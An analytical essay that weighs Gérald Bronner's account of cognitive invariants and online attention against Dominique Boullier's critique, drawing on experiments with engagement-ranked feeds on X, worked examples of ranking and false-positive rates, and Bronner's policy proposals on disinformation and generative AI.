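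One of Bronner's own examples undermines the idea that choices alone reveal what people want. It is a well-known experiment about a deadly disease threatening 600 people. When subjects were offered a programme that would certainly save 200 people or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. A second group was offered the same options described in terms of deaths, so the certain option meant that 400 people would die. With this wording, 78% gambled and support for the certain option fell to 22%. Bronner uses the experiment to show how much presentation matters, but it also shows that the two groups mostly made opposite choices between identical outcomes.

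Something similar may be true of sharing. Stanford University reports that Ugander points to work by psychologists who asked people to think about accuracy before they shared anything. This reduced how much false news people shared, but not how much true news. So they had been sharing at least some false stories that they would have held back after a moment's thought.

### "We are that, but not only that"

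Bronner accepts that people are capable of such reflection, and he uses this point to dispute two political accounts of what the internet has revealed.

Bronner describes the story that blames society or the market as the myth of "denatured man". He finds a religious version in monotheism, which treats sexual temptation as coming from outside, and a vaguely Rousseauist version in modern politics. Masingue also names Noam Chomsky and the Frankfurt School, a group of German critics of capitalism. Bronner thinks this "naive anthropology" leads to disappointing policies at best and mass murder at worst, because people never turn into the new man the reformers expect.

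The other is the neo-populist story that the people's first intuitions are right. Bronner says he knows of no greater class contempt, because this story assumes that ordinary people can't do better. He wants what he calls equality from above, in which anyone, whatever their background, can learn to reason methodically. According to Masingue, Bronner also rejects the misanthropic story that human beings are simply bad.

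Bronner replies to all of them that "we are that, but not only that". This works well against the neo-populists, because a temptation isn't wise just because many people share it, as the example of the 10-euro ball shows.

Bronner's argument works less well against critics of the market. Most of them can accept that people like sex and quarrels and still say that companies choose which appetites to cater to. Only experiments that change what a feed contains can show how much that choice matters. Wanting a website to order its posts differently is not an attempt to create a new man, so the history of massacres has little bearing on the proposal.

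The reply also creates a problem for Bronner, because if we are "not only that", the traces are an incomplete record of human nature and leave out the part on which he places his hopes. Boullier notes that Bronner acknowledges only near the end of the book, and without citing a study, that the brain can weigh short-term pleasures against longer plans. In a realistic anthropology, this ability would surely have received as many chapters as the clashes.

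### Do invariants leave room for history?

Boullier objects to the very idea of invariants. He argues that explaining people's behaviour by a brain unchanged since the origin of *Homo sapiens* leaves out every difference of period, place and culture. He adds that nobody has tested whether cognitive biases are universal, and that psychologists get their results from artificial tasks far removed from ordinary life. Darcy et al. (2025) similarly argue in *Lutter contre la désinformation* that the fight against disinformation rests on a simplistic model of human psychology.

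Some of this criticism is too strong. The *Nature* study on approaching objects did, by Bronner's account, find the same error across cultures. The Upworthy experiments took place on a real website, with readers who were there for their own reasons. Boullier also claims that Bronner's theory leads to political impotence, because nothing can be done about traits as old as the species. This doesn't follow, since hunger is as old as the species and diets have still changed enormously.

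Bronner's example of French television is more telling. In a passage quoted by Boullier, he writes that when the state relaxed its control of television, the result was what one always observes, an unveiling of our most immediate appetites. Boullier asks who made the decision, with what ideology, and whether the same thing happened in every country. Bronner does have a reply to the general charge. A constant trait can explain a new result if the conditions have changed, just as gravity helps explain a flood once somebody has opened a dam. But the conditions also shape the result, and Bronner says much less about them than about the constant trait.

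Bronner leaves out social differences between audiences, such as those Cordonier and Brest found in the Fondation Descartes study. Men, people living alone and supporters of the Yellow Vests were over-represented among visitors to general disinformation sites, while women, people over fifty and people without jobs, including the retired, were over-represented among visitors to sites with false health information. Bronner's invariants may explain why such sites attract anyone at all, but they can't explain why the two kinds attract such different people, since everyone shares the invariants by definition.

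## Recommender systems, generative AI and Bronner's remedies

People with identical appetites will see different things online if different software selects their posts. Bronner and Boullier disagree about how much this matters.

### A burglary without a burglar

Bronner writes in *Apocalypse cognitive* that screens and those who profit from them are "only the mediators" between a hypermodern market and an ancestral brain. In his June 2021 talk, he called the screen merely the murder weapon. Boullier replies that the book describes a burglary without a burglar, because Bronner says someone is stealing our attention but never says who. He thinks Bronner should have explained how YouTube, Facebook and Twitter began to make money at the end of the 2000s. These platforms introduced metrics meant to show advertisers that their ads worked, and media companies went from counting audiences to counting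 reactions. Boullier also regrets that Bronner doesn't mention captology, the study of how to design technology that changes people's behaviour.

The accusation is a little unfair, since Bronner does cite a former Facebook executive on algorithms built to strengthen addictions. But when critics of the market make a similar point about automated advertising auctions, he answers that advertising only plays on short-term interest, which he traces back to the invariants. By 2023 he had moved somewhat closer to Boullier's view and came close to blaming the platforms. He told Markert that algorithms increasingly determine what has editorial value, and that Facebook had for years promoted posts that drew an angry emoticon, because anger kept people on the site.

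### How engagement ranking works

A recommender system that ranks by engagement predicts what a user will do with each available post, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring post at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's software made ten such predictions for each post, including whether the user would retweet, reply or linger for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

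Suppose the software has two posts for a user called Claire. One explains a pension reform and the other insults the party she votes for. The software uses her past behaviour to predict how likely she is to like each post and how likely she is to reply to it. The company decides how much each reaction counts. The numbers here are invented.

| | Explanation | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 2% |
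| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Score if a reply counts the same as a like | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Score if a reply counts ten times as much | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Claire sees the explanation first with equal weights and the insult first with the other weights, though her brain is the same in both cases. If she then writes a furious reply, the software counts it as a success and predicts more replies to insults in future. So Bronner is right that the software needs human dispositions to work on, but the same dispositions can produce very different feeds.

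Something like this seems to have happened on X (formerly Twitter). Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X promoted posts at odds with users' own values, possibly because people replied to posts they disliked. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected their algorithmic feed and their feed of followed accounts, and answered a questionnaire about their values. The report adds that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since changed the algorithm and cut its recommendations of such "rage bait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, changing the algorithm removed about nine-tenths of these recommendations without any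 change in human nature.

Ranking also affects the people who write posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they learn from it which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. Bronner says that supply follows demand, but on Clementson's account it follows whatever the ranking promotes, which may be only loosely related to what readers want.

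### When people use a platform more and enjoy it less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. While the reflective self is interested, each item gives it an average value *v*, but it also loses *W*, the value of whatever the user could be doing elsewhere. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self wants the next item with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", and when it does, the user carries on without deciding anything. This means that the user often stays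 for a while after the reflective self has had enough. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part it regrets. In the table, *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the content gets steadily more moreish.

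| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Usage rises by half while the benefit to the user falls to zero. Beyond that point, a visit would do more harm than good, and the reflective self, anticipating this, stops visiting altogether. The company's usage figures improve month after month until its most active user deletes the account.

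But people also stay longer when content gets better. If *p* is zero and *q* rises to 0.83, the user again views six items, which are now worth 3 to them instead of 1.5. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two cases apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, but in their model users can still end up worse off. This gives Bronner some support, because the harm arises from the user's own weakness. However, the platform chooses the content, and so chooses how often it appeals to that weakness. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which not every user would accept. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real feeds make people want to keep scrolling.

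### Experiments on real feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranking's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Participants slightly preferred the ranking's tweets overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set (−0.18).

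Critics of such audits often object, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes, that algorithms merely reflect preferences learned from users. Milli and colleagues have a good answer because they asked users what they wanted. At least in politics, Twitter's ranking gave people what they reacted to rather than what they said they wanted, as Boullier would expect.

Another of their results fits Bronner's argument better. When they reordered each person's tweets by stated preference, anger fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side became rarer. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. So people still have some appetite for conflict when they reflect on what they want to see. The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so a larger pool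 might have shown less of this appetite.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues went further and changed what people saw, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. They used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

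People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American feelings took about three years to shift by that much. Anger while reading fell by about five points out of 100 among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about as much among those who saw more, though this effect had gone by the final survey. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the order of posts must have caused the differences.

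The engagement results are harder for both Bronner and Boullier to explain. Participants in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their controls, yet the time they spent on X and the number of posts they liked or shared did not change significantly. Hostile political posts also attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. If quarrels were as irresistible as Bronner thinks, hiding them should have made X noticeably less attractive. The results also make it harder for Boullier to argue that X needs quarrels for its advertising revenue. A longer or larger trial might still find a modest effect.

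*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned the 4,965 participants in their main sample to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The algorithm had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties.

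Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that a likely reason was that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was switched off. Someone who later examined these users' chronological feeds would mistake the activists' posts for the users' own free choice.

This trial favours Boullier more clearly than the other two. A taste for fear and conflict that all humans share doesn't by itself explain why a feed would make Americans more conservative. Still, the effect appeared only among people who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, and they may be unusual. The rest were on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. In a survey of Americans, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds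 and 26% algorithmic ones, although the heaviest users leaned the other way. Many people may be using the algorithm only because they never changed the setting.

### What Bronner would do

Boullier wrote in April 2021 that Bronner's only solution was to do nothing. In his talk two months later, Bronner proposed several measures.

Bronner, who sits on the scientific council of the French education ministry, cares most about teaching critical thinking. He wants pupils to recognise when a quick answer is likely to be wrong and slow thought is worth the effort, though he doesn't expect schools to abolish errors of reasoning. There is some evidence for related training. According to Polytechnique Insights' *The information war*, research with more than 37,000 participants found that showing people manipulation techniques in advance improved their judgement without making them distrustful. But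 such lessons strengthen only the reflective self, and in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues the impulsive self moves on to the next video before the reflective self can act.

Bronner's other proposals concern the platforms. He thinks true information about a vaccine should appear above false information, and that software should slow the spread of posts it flags as possibly false. He calls this "algorithmic viscosity". Neither measure requires deleting anything, though he admits that all regulation restricts free expression and that some sacrifices will probably be necessary.

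He said that reliable detectors can already spot 80% of false information, but that the more important question is how many true items they flag by mistake. He added that even a rate of 20% would be worrying. That rate is worse than it sounds when most posts are true. Suppose that 50 posts out of 1,000 are false, a share close to the 5% of news time that Cordonier and Brest found people spent on unreliable sources.

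| | Slowed | Not slowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True posts | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 posts that the system slows, 190 (83%) are true. Most people guess a much lower share because they forget how many true posts the system can misjudge. Bronner may have meant that 20% of the flagged posts would turn out to be true. The system would then slow only ten true posts along with the 40 false ones, but for that it could misjudge only 1% of true posts. Slowing a true post does less harm than deleting it, but a warning about contaminated food is of little use if it arrives three days late.

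Piccardi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by ranking posts by hostility, which a reader can judge from the text alone. Somebody still has to decide what counts as hostile. Bronner doesn't want private companies to make such decisions alone, because they have no political legitimacy, and he doesn't expect a ministry of truth. He suggests an international body like the IPCC, the panel that assesses climate research for governments. It would include lawyers, algorithm specialists and the big platforms. The comparison is imperfect because the IPCC spends years reviewing published research, while rumours have to be answered the same day. Boullier would presumably also object to including the platforms.

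### The commission of 2022

President Emmanuel Macron asked Bronner to chair a commission on disinformation, "Les Lumières à l'ère numérique" ("The Enlightenment in the Digital Age"), which made thirty recommendations in January 2022. The commission wanted France to make critical thinking and media education a national cause, and to make people who knowingly spread harmful false news liable in the civil courts. It also wanted to stop automated advertising from funding disinformation sites, so Bronner did not ignore advertising entirely.

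Later that year the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Bronner's group deserves little credit for the law, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2020. In France, progress on the group's other concerns has been uneven. The government published a national strategy against information manipulation in February 2026, but a criticism published in Polytechnique Insights is that most of its objectives concern platforms and that it neglects citizens' resilience, which was Bronner's priority.

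In June 2026 the Académie des technologies was still recommending that France cut off advertising money for disinformation. Its report, Weil and Curien's *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique*, also argues that platforms act as editors and that the law should impose editorial liability for some of their algorithms. Bronner is a member of the academy, but these are not necessarily his views.

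So the charge that Bronner would do nothing is wrong, although Boullier could fairly say that he would do too little. In a 2020 book, Boullier had set out four ways of breaking up the social media companies. Bronner would change the order and speed of posts but leave the companies intact and still earning money from attention. By 2023 he was telling Markert that teaching methodical thinking was the best way to regulate the market without restricting freedom. The experiments on X suggest that he was giving up too soon on his better idea of changing the ranking.

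### From choosing content to making it

In August 2025 Bronner published a sequel, *À l'assaut du réel* ("Storming Reality"). Its publisher, Presses universitaires de France, announced it as a book about desires that have escaped all regulation and now shape people's relation to reality. Bronner again starts from a trait he considers invariant in humans, who are "magician monkeys" that want the world to obey their wishes. His examples include "shifters", who try to project their minds into imaginary universes, and "therians", who identify as animals or other non-human beings.

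The software that ranked Claire's posts was a recommender system, which selects from what other people have made. It can show her an insult only if somebody has written one. Generative AI can write the insult, or a flattering story about her party, as soon as anyone asks. In 2022, Kleinberg and colleagues jokingly compared platforms to a host who could bioengineer crisps to maximise consumption, although the platforms were only choosing from an enormous stock of existing content. The comparison is almost literal for generative AI, because it can produce new content.

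However, the examples of Bronner's that have attracted attention are mostly about deception. The review *Nouvelles manières d'accommoder le réel* cites scientific reports, impeccable in form, that ChatGPT wrote on the benefits of drugs that don't exist. It also mentions his fear that robots talking to robots could lead to a "terminal stage" in the corruption of reality. In an October 2025 talk reported in Louis Bachelier Institute's *Back to Future Conversations* (2025), Bronner said that AI images were blurring the boundary with reality, and that AI increasingly ran the fake accounts used to simulate public support for a cause. Such accounts are hard to fit into a theory in which supply follows the audience's demand, because they serve the wishes of whoever runs them, which their readers may not share.

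AI has little to do with the stranger communities Bronner describes. Shifting is a mental exercise, and Japan's *hikikomori*, young people who withdraw to their bedrooms, appeared in the 1980s, as he says in a January interview, Polytechnique Insights' *Are modern uncertainties fragmenting our shared sense of reality?* (2026). He mentions AI only briefly there, as part of a technological revolution that "profoundly disrupts who we are as human beings". He doesn't say how, and the idea that people will use AI to replace reality with what they wish for remains a conjecture.

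Generative AI could also counter the deregulation he worries about. Élise Hermant, head of communication at the bank BNP Paribas, said at the October 2025 event that the major language models still give weight to official sources. A search engine returns a page of links, which may include the flat-Earth video. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and the company that trained it has a lot of influence over that answer. If people come to rely on chatbots, the cognitive market will have gatekeepers again.
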